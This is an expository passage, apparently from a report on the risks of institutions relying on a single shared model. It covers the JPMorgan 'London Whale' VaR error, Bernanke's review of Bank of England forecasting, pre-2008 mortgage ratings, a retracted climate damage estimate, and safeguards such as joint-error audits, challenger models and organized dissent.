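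### The Bank of England's work on herding

AI systems can also cause trouble by acting alike, even when none has made an error. If twenty funds' trading agents respond to the same bad news by selling, each sale may be sensible, but together they can push prices down far enough to force others to sell. *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services* (Breeden, 2026), a letter from the Bank's deputy governor to a parliamentary committee, describes simulations the Bank is developing with other countries' authorities to find out when trading agents would herd this way. The letter gives no results. The work may also test whether changing the agents' objectives would help.

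Breeden wrote in April that financial firms had not yet adopted advanced AI in a way that posed a risk to the whole system, but that this could change quickly. The autumn survey supports the first claim. According to DIGIT, 80 percent of firms that answered the full questionnaire had deployed AI agents, but only 2 percent had agents with broad autonomy. No more than 9 percent expected to use agents within a year for sensitive tasks such as executing trades or initiating payments.

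By November the Bank of England was more concerned. Its *Financial Stability Report* (2026) warns that advances in AI are deepening the connections between financial firms through common technologies and suppliers. Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026) reports that the Bank's Financial Policy Committee also considered what could happen when many agents respond to similar information. These warnings do not include a measured correlation between firms' decisions.

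Britain has already acted on the risk that a supplier fails. *Bank of England says it is testing AI risks to financial system* (Bruce, 2026) reports that the parliamentary committee's chair complained in April that the Treasury had not used its powers over critical suppliers. The Treasury has since designated Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft and Oracle. But Wraight notes that the oversight is limited to resilience. A model that gave every bank the same wrong answer would meet that standard if it ran without interruption.

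### What firms' answers leave out

These surveys count systems and suppliers, so an AI model that only summarizes meetings counts the same as one that everybody consults before approving a loan. A survey could detect the heat pump company's problem only if it included a question about whether the people who check a forecast use the same model as the people who made it.

Firms can also report only the model use they know about. An employee may ask a chatbot about a market without telling anyone, and a specialist vendor's product may run on a model that the firm already uses elsewhere. Kim and colleagues found that two differently branded models gave almost identical wrong answers, which suggests that even a careful firm could count one model as two. Only a quarter of British respondents claimed deep knowledge of outside systems, so such mistakes are probably common. They would make firms appear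 to have more independent sources than they do.

A count of models also doesn't measure how often people disagree with them. Two insurers that each use one catastrophe model would look the same in the Bermuda survey, even if underwriters overruled the model every week at one and never at the other.

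## Case reports of institutions that relied on one model

Surveys can count the firms that rely on one model, but only an investigation can trace an error from the person who made it to the people who approved it. Many of the best-documented cases come from finance, where the losses are large and official inquiries can obtain emails and question witnesses. The JPMorgan and Bank of England cases each involved people at a single institution, while errors in mortgage ratings and a climate damage estimate spread to many institutions at once.

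### JPMorgan's value-at-risk model

In 2012 JPMorgan Chase, the largest bank in the United States, lost about $6.2 billion on credit derivatives, contracts whose value depends on whether borrowers repay their debts. The loss came from a portfolio run by London traders in the Chief Investment Office, a unit that invested the bank's surplus deposits. The traders expanded the portfolio from $51 billion to $157 billion in the first three months of the year, according to the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *JPMorgan Chase Whale Trades* (2013). The title refers to one of the traders, nicknamed the London Whale.

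The unit measured its risk partly by value-at-risk (VaR), an estimate of the loss that a portfolio should exceed only rarely, for example on one trading day in 20. People at every level used this number. Peter Weiland, the unit's head of market risk, testified that he did not approve individual trades, because traders could take any positions within their limits. Risk managers compared VaR with its limit every day. Ina Drew, who ran the unit, relied on reports that included VaR. The bank also added the unit's VaR to a firm-wide total, and investors saw it in the quarterly accounts.

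In January 2012 the growing positions pushed VaR over its limit. The traders could have sold some of them, but the unit was waiting for the bank to approve a new VaR model. In a late January email, the writer estimated the unit's VaR at about $76 million under the new model, compared with more than $115 million under the old one. The writer expected approval by Monday and said the "limit issues" should then end. In another email, an employee wanted to keep up the pressure on the colleagues validating the model. The new model took effect on January 30 and appeared to halve VaR immediately (Metrick, 2019, *JPMorgan Chase London Whale C*).

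The bank's task force later found that the new model ran on a series of spreadsheets, that employees copied data into them by hand, and that one formula was wrong. The formula should have divided the change in a rate by the average of the old and new rates, but it divided by their sum instead. Because the sum is twice the average, this halved every measured movement and probably made the market look about half as volatile as it was.

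The limit stayed the same but now allowed much more risk, and no one had to argue for raising it. If the old model's figure was right, a portfolio that measured $76 million under the new model carried about one and a half times that much risk. A risk manager who compared the new figure with the limit would have found nothing wrong, and neither would an executive who checked the risk manager's report.

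### The other risk measures at JPMorgan

JPMorgan had several measures of risk for the portfolio that lost money, and some of them showed clear signs of danger, so the loss can't be explained by the bank having only one model.

| Date in 2012 | Measure | Result | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late January | VaR, old model | More than $115 million, with limit breaches | The unit changed models |
| Late January | VaR, new model | About $76 million | Staff expected the breaches to end |
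| Early March | Comprehensive risk measure, the worst case over a year | A possible loss of $6 billion | Weiland called the numbers "garbage" |
| March 22 | Loss if credit spreads widened by 10 percent | Over the limit | Drew halted trading the next day |

JPMorgan began calculating the comprehensive risk measure because regulators were about to require it. At the Senate hearing, Carl Levin, the subcommittee's chairman, read out the emails in which Weiland dismissed the result as two to three times what the unit had seen before. The bank's head of quantitative research attributed the increase to the portfolio's growth of $33 billion in January and February. The estimate was very close to the actual loss.

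VaR and the comprehensive measure estimate different losses, so a low VaR did not contradict the $6 billion figure. VaR estimates the loss on a bad day, but the traders could not have exited their positions in a day. According to an April email, they held $82.2 billion of one credit index, equal to 10 to 15 days of all trading in it. Even a correctly programmed VaR model would therefore have been a poor guide to what the bank could lose while it tried to sell.

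A much simpler measure finally led to action. It estimated what the portfolio would lose if credit spreads, the extra interest that risky borrowers pay, widened by 10 percent. Metrick reports that Drew ordered an immediate halt to trading on March 23, when she learned that the portfolio had exceeded the limit on this measure the day before. But a second or third model helps only if someone has to act on it, and the traders and their managers had disregarded several other measures and limits that quarter.

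### Who could have caught the error

The VaR model's validators had the best chance to find the spreadsheet error. They could also have asked why a change of method reduced measured risk so sharply just when the unit needed a lower number. The Systemic Risk of Modelling Working Party observed that people look harder for errors when a result surprises them. JPMorgan's result was surprising but also welcome, which may have made people less likely to look.

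Trading partners provided evidence that did not depend on the bank's models. In April some of them disputed the unit's valuations when working out the collateral each side owed, and a JPMorgan employee wrote that this "isn't a good sign on our valuation process". The valuations were unreliable, with one report putting the loss for April 10 at $5.7 million and another at $394.7 million. As late as April, someone in the bank estimated that the portfolio could lose no more than $200 million, leaving aside very unfavourable valuations.

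On January 30, the bank told the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, that the portfolio would shrink in 2012. According to Levin, the unit then stopped sending the OCC one standard management report from January to April and another, on verified profits and losses, in February and March. The OCC therefore lacked figures it should have had, which could have alerted it to the portfolio's growth.

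Drew blamed the failure of her oversight on the new VaR model, which she testified "significantly understated the real risks" reported to her, and on some of the London staff, who she said had minimized losses and hidden information. Both explanations served her interests, but the bank's figures support the first. In April it told investors that the unit's average VaR for the first quarter had been $67 million. In May, after returning to the old model, it revised the figure to $129 million.

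### What the JPMorgan inquiries concluded

The task force blamed poor judgment in the unit as well as weak controls. It found that the unit's risk committee rarely met, that some risk managers did not feel independent enough to challenge the traders, and that the unit's new chief risk officer was still learning the job while the traders built the positions. It also judged the bank's approval of the VaR model inadequate. A board committee reviewed the evidence separately and agreed with the substance of this account, according to JPMorgan Chase's *Form 8-K* (2013), a filing with the US securities regulator.

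The changes that followed dealt largely with oversight. The board committee asked for more systematic reports on model risk and model approval, and wanted internal auditors with expertise in risk to examine the risk department. Ashley Bacon, the bank's acting chief risk officer, told the Senate that the investment unit's risk chief now reported to him and that the risk department controlled that person's pay and promotion. The unit's risk committee began to meet weekly and included managers from outside the unit.

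The Senate investigators grouped their documents under the headings of increasing risk, hiding losses and disregarding limits. The faulty model relates mostly to the last. The spreadsheet error removed one constraint on the portfolio at a critical time, but it cannot explain why people ignored the other warnings or misvalued the positions, so it probably accounts for only part of the loss. The case is better evidence that people with an interest in the result can make a control useless by changing the model behind it.

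### The Bank of England's central forecast

The Bank of England also relies on one official view of the future, though its problems did not involve concealment. Its nine-member Monetary Policy Committee sets British interest rates. Every quarter, Bank staff start drafting a three-year forecast about six weeks before a policy meeting. Staff and committee members then revise it together, and the committee approves and publishes it. Journalists and investors pay close attention to the forecast because the Bank uses it to explain decisions more often than other central banks use theirs.

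The main model behind this forecast is COMPASS, which the Bank introduced in 2011. It is a set of equations that describe how households, firms and the Bank respond to one another. Staff also use other models and sources, and adjust the results using their judgment.

In November 2021 the Bank of England's Monetary Policy Committee (MPC) expected inflation to peak at about 5 percent in April 2022. Inflation reached 9 percent that April and 11.1 percent in October. The Bank's governing body then asked Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the US Federal Reserve, to review its forecasting. He and his assistants conducted about 60 interviews and attended staff meetings before the November 2023 decision, and he sat in on the committee's policy discussions.

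In *Forecasting for monetary policy making and communication at the Bank of England*, Bernanke (2024) found the most serious faults in the Bank's tools. Some important software was out of date, and COMPASS had "significant shortcomings". Staff had added so many makeshift fixes over the years that the whole system was hard to use. They were best placed to notice its faults, but work on the next forecast left them too little time to maintain the models, stress-test them or fit them to new data.

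The condition of the Bank's tools also made errors harder to find. The model's complexity limited how far staff could run alternative scenarios, use past mistakes to improve the models, or try a different kind of model. An institution that shares one model needs these checks most.

Bernanke recommended replacing COMPASS or at least thoroughly revamping it. He said a new framework should not assume that people's long-term expectations of inflation always stay close to the target, and should let rising prices push up wages as well as rising wages push up prices. It should also include detailed models of energy and housing and pay more attention to supply disruptions. He added that the Bank's framework already had some of these features, so the list is not a diagnosis of what went wrong in 2021 and 2022.

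### Small revisions and judgments that "paper over" problems

Bernanke also criticized how the Bank moved from one forecast to the next. Staff and committee members usually started from the last forecast and made small adjustments, which he called incrementalism. They also used judgments that "paper over problems with the models". He argued that both habits can make an institution slower to recognize that the economy has changed.

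Suppose the economy changes so that a model predicts inflation 2 percentage points too low. If forecasters raise each quarterly forecast by half a point, they need a year to close the gap, and each forecast looks like a sensible update of the one before. Physicists corrected Millikan's low value for the electron's charge in the same gradual way.

Now suppose the forecasters notice the problem at once and add 2 points by judgment. The published forecast is right, but the model is still wrong, and someone who compares published forecasts with outcomes will find no error. When staff next use the model for a different question, such as the effect of a rise in interest rates, the fault may affect the answer without anyone realizing it.

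Judgment was still useful here. At the heat pump company, a forecaster who added an allowance for the new heating networks would have helped more than rerunning the model any number of times. The Bank lacked a routine for learning from such corrections. Bernanke wants staff to point out large forecast errors and trace their sources, and to examine any variable whose forecast consistently depends more on judgment than on the models. Staff and the MPC would then meet regularly to decide whether a key assumption needs more than the usual small revision.

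He found a related problem in the assumptions the forecast takes from outside. The Bank normally assumes that interest rates will follow the path investors expect, even when the committee disagrees. Investors also study the forecast for clues about future rates, so the Bank and investors may partly be hearing their own earlier opinions back from each other. Committee members could offset an assumption they dislike by adjusting the forecast, but this would give investors a false impression of where members think rates should go.

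### Other central banks made similar errors

Bernanke compared the Bank of England's forecasts since 2015 with those of the US Federal Reserve, the European Central Bank, and the central banks of Canada, New Zealand, Norway and Sweden. The Bank's forecasts had become significantly less accurate in recent years, but those of the other central banks and other British forecasters had worsened to a comparable degree. The pandemic, the rise in energy prices after Russia invaded Ukraine, and the long disruption of supply chains were hard to foresee, and financial markets and outside experts generally missed them too. He concluded that unusually large errors were "probably inevitable".

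The other central banks did not use COMPASS for their forecasts, so its particular faults cannot explain why they went wrong at the same time. Even with modern software and a better model, the Bank of England would probably have missed much of the rise in inflation. Britain's experience is therefore weak evidence that relying on one model caused the forecast errors, but it is good evidence that an overloaded model makes errors harder to study afterwards.

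The comparison does not rule out that central bankers shared a mistaken theory of inflation as well as a run of bad luck, since they read the same research and often build similar models. Bernanke allows for this when he writes that any faults in method were typical of central banks. Jo and colleagues had the same difficulty with language models, where a shared blind spot and a hard question can produce the same pattern of errors.

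To help tell these causes of error apart, forecasters could put actual energy prices into their old models and recalculate inflation. Any error that disappears came from failing to predict energy prices, which hardly anyone could do, and the rest must come from something else, such as the model or the judgments. Bernanke recommends that the Bank regularly divide its past errors in roughly this way.

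The Bank promised to act on all of the review's recommendations, and had begun upgrading its data systems before the review appeared. In May 2025 it published two alternative scenarios for inflation alongside its main forecast. Since November 2025 the minutes of policy meetings have included a short account of each member's reasoning, which lets outsiders see where members disagree about the outlook. These reforms change how the committee presents its views. Replacing COMPASS will take longer, and Bernanke proposed no deadline for it.

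### Mortgage ratings before 2008

Before the 2008 financial crisis, unconnected institutions relied on the same few estimates of mortgage risk, which came from the rating agencies Moody's, Standard & Poor's and Fitch. Banks used the agencies' methods to design securities that would get a high rating. Investors used the ratings to decide what to buy, risk officers used them to set limits, and regulators let banks hold less capital against highly rated securities.

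The securities worked by dividing up losses. A bank pooled thousands of mortgages and sold bonds that the borrowers' payments would repay. Holders of the junior bonds took the first losses, so holders of the senior bonds lost money only if a large share of borrowers defaulted. Banks then created collateralized debt obligations, or CDOs, by pooling junior and middle-ranking bonds from many such deals and dividing the new pool in the same way.

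The safety of the senior bonds depends heavily on how likely the loans or bonds in the pool are to default together. To represent this, many credit models give each asset the same kind of hidden score that Li and Hai use for judges, with a common factor such as the state of the housing market. An asset defaults if its score falls below a cutoff, which the modeller sets to match the asset's chance of default, p.

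Suppose a very large pool contains assets of equal size that are worth nothing after a default, and that senior bondholders lose money if more than 20 percent of the assets default. With a correlation of ρ between hidden scores, the probability of that is

Φ((Φ⁻¹(p) − √(1−ρ) · Φ⁻¹(0.2)) / √ρ)

The table gives the results for two default rates. The numbers are invented and are not the agencies' own assumptions.

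| Correlation of hidden scores (ρ) | Senior bonds lose money if each asset has a 5% chance of default | If each asset has a 10% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% |
| 0.05 | 0.01% | 2.0% |
| 0.1 | 0.4% | 6.3% |
| 0.3 | 4.3% | 14.6% |

At a default rate of 5 percent, raising the correlation from 0.05 to 0.3 increases the senior bondholders' risk from about one in 9,000 to one in 23. The expected number of defaults is the same in both cases, but the higher correlation makes them more likely to happen together.

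A CDO made the correlation much harder to judge. In a big pool of mortgages, individual misfortunes such as illness or divorce mostly average out, so whether a junior bond from that pool fails depends almost entirely on house prices and the economy. A national fall in house prices can destroy most of a hundred junior bonds in the same year, even if they come from a hundred different pools and may look well diversified. The correct correlation for these bonds was therefore much higher than for the individual mortgages behind them.

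The agencies had hardly any data on how often such bonds failed together. Gary Witt, a former manager at Moody's, told the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which Congress set up, that the agency had made up its correlation figures. In 2005 Moody's introduced new estimates based on data from the previous 20 years. House prices had mostly risen in that period, so the data contained few of the joint failures the agency needed to measure.

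About 80 percent of a typical collateralized debt obligation (CDO) received the top rating, AAA, although the bonds in it generally had much lower ratings. Moody's later downgraded 83 percent of the mortgage securities it had rated AAA in 2006.

An investor could seek a second opinion from another rating agency, but that agency worked from the same short history of rising prices. The people who noticed the problem mostly used other evidence. A few hedge funds examined the loans themselves, found many borrowers who could not afford their payments, and bet against the bonds. Risk officers at the banks could have done the same check, but the AAA rating gave them a reason not to.

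The commission concluded in 2011 that the crisis could not have happened without the rating agencies. It blamed their models, pressure from the banks that paid for the ratings, the agencies' pursuit of market share, and their lack of staff. Six of the commission's ten members endorsed the main report. Three of the four dissenters also listed failures in credit ratings among the essential causes, so this conclusion had wider support than the report as a whole.

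Besides the error in the correlation assumption, the ratings understated how likely individual borrowers were to default, because lenders had relaxed their standards. In the invented example, which starts from a default rate of 5 percent and a correlation of 0.1, doubling the default rate raises the senior bondholders' risk from 0.4 to 6.3 percent, while tripling the correlation raises it to 4.3 percent. Doing both raises it to 14.6 percent. The agencies also had a financial reason to accept convenient assumptions, and a better formula would not have removed it.

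### A damage estimate in central banks' climate scenarios

A similar problem came to light at central banks in 2025, before anyone could trace a loss to it. Many of them use scenarios from the Network for Greening the Financial System (NGFS), a group of 147 central banks and supervisors, to test how banks and insurers would cope with climate change. The scenarios combine climate and economic models with a damage function, a formula that converts changes in climate into economic losses.

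In November 2024 the NGFS released Phase V, the fifth version of its long-term scenarios. Its new damage function came from a paper that Kotz and colleagues had published in *Nature* that April. They used records from more than 1,600 regions and estimated that climate change would lower average incomes by 19 percent by mid-century, compared with a world without further warming.

The NGFS had sensible reasons for the choice. The new function accounted for variations in temperature and rainfall as well as average temperature (NGFS, 2025). It also let a climate shock reduce growth for several years, a compromise between older methods that treated the harm as brief and those that treated it as permanent. The NGFS had published warnings about the limits of its estimates, which left out sea-level rise and future adaptation.

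*Nature* published other economists' criticisms of the paper in August 2025. One group found that the results depended heavily on Uzbekistan, where the economic data contained errors. Without that country, the estimated loss by 2100 under high emissions fell from 62 to 23 percent. When Kotz and colleagues corrected the data and revised their method, the estimated loss by mid-century fell only from 19 to 17 percent.

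Another criticism was that errors in the data were correlated. Neighbouring regions often have good and bad years together, so they are not independent evidence of the climate's effects. By the formula for the effective number of judges, 20 regions whose errors have a correlation of 0.5 are equivalent to only 20/(1 + 19 × 0.5), or about 1.9, independent regions. An analysis that ignores this correlation makes its estimates look far more precise than they are.

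*Nature* retracted the paper on December 3, 2025. On the same day NGFS explained which of its results depended on the paper.

| Scenario output | Affected by the retraction? |
|---|---|
| Phase V losses from gradual climate change, which the NGFS calls chronic physical risk | Yes |
| The "integrated run" of one economic model, REMIND-MAgPIE, in which climate damage alters the path to lower emissions | Yes |
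| Other emissions pathways and economic results that reflect only the transition to cleaner energy | No |
| Long-term losses from sudden events such as storms, which came unchanged from Phase IV | No |
| Short-term scenarios | No |

The NGFS did not issue a replacement damage estimate with the retraction notice. It left the Phase V results available with a warning and planned to use an updated method in the next long-term scenarios, scheduled for the end of 2026. It also set up an independent scientific advisory committee. Kotz and colleagues planned to submit a new version of their paper for review.

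Any central bank could have tested the paper by leaving out one country at a time, a common check on such results. But each of the 147 members could reasonably assume that *Nature*'s reviewers or the NGFS had checked it well enough. The NGFS notes that its scenarios are not forecasts and that banks remain responsible for their own risk management. This warning is fair, but a small bank is unlikely to have staff who can re-estimate a global damage function.

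Sharing one model also had advantages here. Critics could concentrate on one published paper, and when they found a fault, the NGFS could warn all its users with one notice and tell them which results to distrust. If 147 central banks had each developed a private estimate, some would probably have made worse mistakes that no outsider saw. A shared model that anyone can inspect may be safer than many secret ones, as long as someone inspects it before people rely on it.

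### Hindsight and missing comparisons

All of these accounts come from people who already knew the outcome. The $6 billion estimate at JPMorgan now looks like an unmistakable warning, but in March 2012 Weiland saw a number two to three times higher than before, from a measure the bank was still introducing. Whether his response was unreasonable depends on how often such measures had raised false alarms, and the quoted emails do not include that information.

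Some of the witnesses and investigators also had a stake in the result. Drew was defending her career, and the most detailed account of the spreadsheet error comes from a task force of JPMorgan's own managers. The bank acknowledged in its filing that regulators and others might focus on different facts and reach different conclusions. The emails the Senate obtained are more reliable than later explanations, but investigators still had to choose which ones to publish.

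Investigators mostly study failures, which makes it easy to blame a common practice for them. Suppose 90 percent of large institutions rely on one main model, and doing so has no effect on their chance of disaster. About 18 of every 20 disasters investigated would still involve an institution that relied on one model. To find out whether this reliance is dangerous, investigators would also have to count the institutions that relied on one model and avoided disaster.

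In these four cases, investigators could also examine the parts of the model. They could read the formula in JPMorgan's spreadsheet and remove Uzbekistan from a dataset. If an institution had relied on a large language model, investigators would find it much harder to identify the step that went wrong, so these cases may make shared errors look easier to trace than they will be in future.

No one can rerun these events with the same institution using several independent models, and this is the most important gap in the evidence. JPMorgan disregarded most of its other risk measures, so another model might have changed nothing. Investors who held ratings from two agencies still lost money. Bernanke's review comes closest to a proper comparison because it examined the Bank of England alongside six other central banks. Considered alone, the Bank's forecast errors of 2021 and 2022 would have looked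 like the result of relying on COMPASS, but the comparison suggests that it would have made most of them anyway.

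## Safeguards and the evidence for them

An institution can keep a shared model and still make its checks more independent. The measures below follow the order an institution would probably take them in, starting with those that need no new model. Few researchers have tested them inside working institutions, so much of the support for them comes from simulations, short experiments and expert advice.

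### Map which checks depend on the model

An institution can start by listing everyone who prepares, checks or approves each important decision, along with the model each person uses and any evidence they have that did not come from it. At the heat pump company, this list would have shown that all four approvals relied on the same model. The only outside evidence would have been the document the reviewer used to correct the mistyped figure.

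Large British banks already keep part of such a list. Under the Prudential Regulation Authority's *Model risk management principles for banks* (2023), a bank should keep an inventory of all its models, with their assumptions, limitations and links to one another. This inventory can show that two models use the same data. The bank also has to record which model each person uses for each check to find out that a risk officer is checking forecasts with the model that produced them.

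Written procedures may leave out an employee's chatbot or a model inside a vendor's product, so it is better to ask people what they looked at in their last few cases. The map should also include AI agents. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes systems in which one organization governs every agent from systems that cross organizational boundaries. An institution can require its own checking agent to run on a different model from the agent it checks, but it usually cannot require this of a supplier's agent, so the map should mark where the institution's control ends.

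### An audit of 200 past cases

The map shows where errors could be shared, and past cases can show whether they were. Suppose a wholesaler has a log of 200 orders, 40 of them placed with new suppliers. Before each order, two reviewers saw the same model's forecast and separately recorded their own predictions of whether the supplier would deliver on time. The wholesaler now knows which orders arrived on time.

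| Orders | Number | First reviewer wrong | Second reviewer wrong | Both wrong | Both wrong if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 200 | 30 | 24 | 12 | 3.6 |
| New suppliers | 40 | 21 | 17 | 11 | 8.9 |
| Established suppliers | 160 | 9 | 7 | 1 | 0.4 |

The first reviewer was wrong on 15 percent of the 200 orders and the second on 12 percent. If their errors were independent, both would be expected to be wrong on 0.15 × 0.12, or 1.8 percent, which is 3.6 orders. Both were wrong on 12 orders. The second reviewer was therefore wrong on 40 percent of the orders the first got wrong.

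If the errors were independent, an overlap of 12 or more would occur in fewer than one in 10,000 such logs. But 200 cases give only a rough estimate of the true rate of joint error, which could easily be anywhere from 3.5 to 10 percent. More accurate reviewers are harder to audit because they make fewer errors. If each had made only 10 errors and they had shared two, the overlap would be four times the 0.5 expected by chance, but an overlap at least that large would still occur by chance about 8 percent of the time.

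Much of the overlap also comes from the difficulty of the cases. Both reviewers did badly on new suppliers, and calculating the baseline separately for new and established suppliers raises it from 3.6 to 9.3. An overlap of 12 or more would then occur by chance about one time in ten. The company still can't conclude that the model is harmless, because the model's lack of data on new suppliers may be what makes them hard to judge. Whatever the cause, the second review catches only 10 of the first reviewer's 21 errors on new suppliers, so the company needs better evidence about those suppliers.

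To find out whether the model causes the overlap, the company could hide the forecast from the second reviewer on a random half of future orders. If this cut the rate at which the second reviewer repeats the first one's errors from 40 to 20 percent, the company would need about 80 first-reviewer errors in each half to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the drop. That would take more than a thousand orders. The company could get an answer faster by planting known errors in practice cases.

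Some decisions are unsuitable for this audit because the institution never learns the outcome of one option. A lender, for example, doesn't find out whether the people it rejected would have repaid.

### Record a judgment before seeing the model's

A reviewer who writes down an estimate before seeing the model's can't anchor on the model's estimate. The institution can also combine this second estimate with the model's. The Systemic Risk of Modelling Working Party similarly recommends that participants in meetings write down their positions before the discussion starts.

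Experiments suggest that recording an answer before seeing an AI's advice makes people more independent but not always more accurate. In *Who Goes First?* (2022), Fogliato and colleagues had 19 veterinary radiologists read X-rays with AI help. Those who recorded a provisional answer first were less likely to agree with the AI, whether it was right or wrong, and less likely to ask a colleague when they disagreed with it. Recording the answer did not slow them down. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested several ways of making people think before they accept AI advice, including having them decide first. These methods reduced reliance on wrong advice, but people gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced it most.

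A reviewer who sticks to a poor first answer may do worse than one who copies a good model. The institution should therefore store both the reviewer's estimate and the model's, and have a rule for combining them or for investigating large differences. The reviewer also needs the underlying evidence, in a file that does not contain the model's forecast. If this is too slow to do at every level, it is most useful to start with the last person who can stop the decision.

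### Keep a second model that can fail differently

The second model should use different data and a different method from the first, as far as the institution can manage. Buying from a second supplier does not ensure this, since two brands may sell nearly the same model. Teams in the US COVID-19 Forecast Hub used different methods but mostly the same case reports, and they missed the same turning points.

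The PRA expects banks to compare a model with "challenger models" where practicable, which it defines as either another implementation of the same theory or an implementation of a different one. The two kinds catch different errors. A second version of JPMorgan's VaR model, written by another team from the same formulas, would probably have exposed the faulty division. A second version of the heat pump company's demand model would still have assumed the old link between new houses and orders. That company needed something like a quarterly survey of builders, which might have been less accurate than the model in most years.

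A less accurate candidate can be a better check on the main model than a more accurate one. Suppose the main model gives a wrong yes-or-no answer in 10 of 100 past cases. Candidate A is also wrong in 10 cases, eight of them the same ones. Candidate B is wrong in 15, only three of them the same. Comparison with A would reveal two of the main model's errors, while comparison with B would reveal seven. But B would also disagree with the main model in 12 cases where the main model was right, so staff would have to look into 19 disagreements to find the seven errors, compared with four disagreements to find two errors using A.

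The working party also recommends using several models, citing its own simulations, expert intuition and the success of ensembles in machine learning. It warns that models that differ in many ways can still make the same wrong prediction about a very rare event.

### Show the disagreement

Since an average can hide a serious warning, the board should see both models' forecasts and a sentence on why they differ. It should also see any adjustments staff have made using their own judgment. The PRA expects banks to report model results with and without such adjustments, so a board can see how much of a figure comes from the model.

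Displaying more information may change nothing by itself. In one of the experiments on automation, richer displays of AI advice did not help people tell good advice from bad, and JPMorgan's managers had several alarming measures available. A disagreement needs to trigger a required response. For example, if two forecasts differ by more than 20 percent, a named person might have to explain the gap in writing before the decision goes ahead. The institution can check past cases to see how often a given limit would have raised a false alarm. An institution that combines votes rather than numerical estimates can also reconsider how many approvals it requires, which was the improvement that took the fewest resources in Li and Hai's tests of AI panels.

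### Plan for the model to be wrong

Even two good models can fail together, so an institution also needs to know how much damage a failure would do. In a reverse stress test, planners start with a disaster and look for the mildest event that could cause it. Suppose the heat pump company can afford to be left with parts for 15,000 units. If it buys parts for 85,000, sales below 70,000 would put it in trouble. The board can then ask what might push sales that low, and someone may think of shared heating networks. The board doesn't have to estimate the probability of such a drop, which is where the demand model would have misled it.

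Insurers have a similar method that needs no catastrophe model. They draw circles on a map, add up everything they insure inside each one, and look for the largest total. A model may show little risk in a city because it assigns an earthquake there a very low probability, but the total shows what the insurer would owe if the model were wrong. The working party sees the crudeness of such methods as an advantage, because a crude method is harder to overfit or to select because it gives a convenient answer.

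It also proposes an industry-wide exercise in which firms assume that a widely used model has a major flaw and work out who would be short of money. Lloyd's or a regulator would have to run it, because firms will not readily show rivals how they use their models. The Bank of England is adding AI scenarios to its cyber and operational tests, according to Breeden. The useful scenario for testing shared error is one in which the AI keeps running but gives everyone the same wrong answer.

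Near misses provide some evidence between disasters. Suppose the heat pump forecast was 20 percent too high one year, but a fire at a competitor's factory brought in enough extra orders to hide the error. Managers could easily take that year as proof that the forecast works. The working party wants firms to treat such close calls as warnings, which requires a culture where people who report a problem are welcome even if it caused no harm.

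### Keep people who can work without it

Pilots practise landing by hand, and the working party suggests that insurers practise for partial and total model failure. An underwriter might price a few old contracts each month without the model, then compare those prices with the model's and with the actual claims. Old cases are safer to practise on than live ones and give the quick feedback that people need to improve. Reviewers also get practice when they record their own estimates before seeing the model's.

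Training people to avoid biases is less promising. The oil and gas industry has long studied anchoring and overconfidence because its mistakes are expensive. The working party reports that training and experience there had positive but rather weak effects. It therefore also recommends changes that work even if people remain biased, such as careful checks of randomly chosen decisions. These checks catch errors in results that reviewers tend to accept without much scrutiny because they look normal. However, staff also spend time checking many decisions that turn out to be fine.

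### The working party's scorecard

The working party turned its account of shared error into a scorecard of ten factors. An insurer rates itself on each from 0 (best) to 5 (worst), multiplies each rating by the factor's weight, adds up the results and divides by 5. The final score runs from 0 to 100, and higher is worse. The table gives the working party's invented example, with the factors in plainer words.

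| Factor | Weight | Rating, first year | Rating, second year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data from first-hand sources | 7 | 2 | 1 |
| Data as detailed as the model needs | 9 | 2 | 2 |
| Model diversity | 14 | 3 | 3 |
| Models chosen for quality rather than convenience | 9 | 3 | 2 |
| Choice of suppliers | 11 | 5 | 3 |
| Time to question the model's output | 10 | 3 | 3 |
| Checks on decisions that look normal | 7 | 4 | 4 |
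| Documented control of the modelling process | 5 | 2 | 3 |
| Spread of insured risks | 14 | 3 | 4 |
| Little business in markets with severe price competition | 14 | 3 | 3 |
| **Total score** | | **61.6** | **57.8** |

The firm improved mainly because new suppliers entered its market, but it lost much of the gain by concentrating on fewer kinds of risk. Its rating of 4 for checking normal-looking decisions means it examined about one in a thousand of them. The best rating requires checking at least one in ten.

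For model diversity, the insurer estimates each model's share of influence on its decisions, x, and calculates

−Σ x ln x / ln n

where n is the number of models. The result is 1 if all the models have equal influence and 0 if one has all of it. In the example, one of three models has five times the influence of each of the others. The shares are 5/7, 1/7 and 1/7, which gives 0.72 and a rating of 3.

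This formula measures how evenly a firm uses its models, but not whether they make different errors. A firm that gave equal influence to three copies of one model would get a perfect rating. An insurer should therefore use the scorecard alongside an audit of joint errors.

The working party describes the scorecard as a rough tool, useful mainly for making people think about how they use models. It advises against using the score to regulate or compare firms, because firms would learn to improve the number without reducing the risk. No one has shown that firms with lower scores suffer fewer shared errors.

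### Trials of organized dissent

Some institutions appoint a devil's advocate to argue against a proposal. In a 1990 meta-analysis of laboratory experiments, Charles Schwenk found that using a devil's advocate led to better decisions than hearing only an expert's recommendation. He could not show the same for dialectical inquiry, in which people debate two opposing plans. The participants were mostly students or managers working on invented business problems.

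Sincere disagreement seems to work better than assigning someone to disagree. *Devil's Advocate versus Authentic Dissent* (Nemeth, Brown and Rogers, 2001) found that a person who really disagreed stimulated more and better ideas than someone playing devil's advocate. A devil's advocate who asks the shared model for counterarguments may miss the model's main fault.

Intelligence agencies have long taught the analysis of competing hypotheses, in which an analyst lists several explanations and checks each piece of evidence against all of them. Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami tested the method in *Boosting Intelligence Analysts' Judgment Accuracy* (2018) and found that analysts who had learned it were slightly less accurate than colleagues who had not. Statistically adjusting each analyst's probabilities so that they added up to 100 percent, then averaging across analysts, cut the average error by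 61 percent.

In a premortem, a group imagines that its plan has failed and writes down why. Veinott, Klein and Wiggins found in 2010 that this lowered people's confidence in a plan more than other ways of criticizing it. They measured confidence rather than results, so the study does not show that the plans improved.

The evidence for red teams, which try to defeat a plan as an opponent would, is mostly case reports. The best-known case is Millennium Challenge 2002, a US military exercise in which Paul Van Riper, a retired general, commanded the enemy side. His simulated attack sank 16 American ships. The organizers restored the ships and restricted what he could do next. A red team can evidently find a weakness that planners missed, but its sponsors can disregard what it finds.

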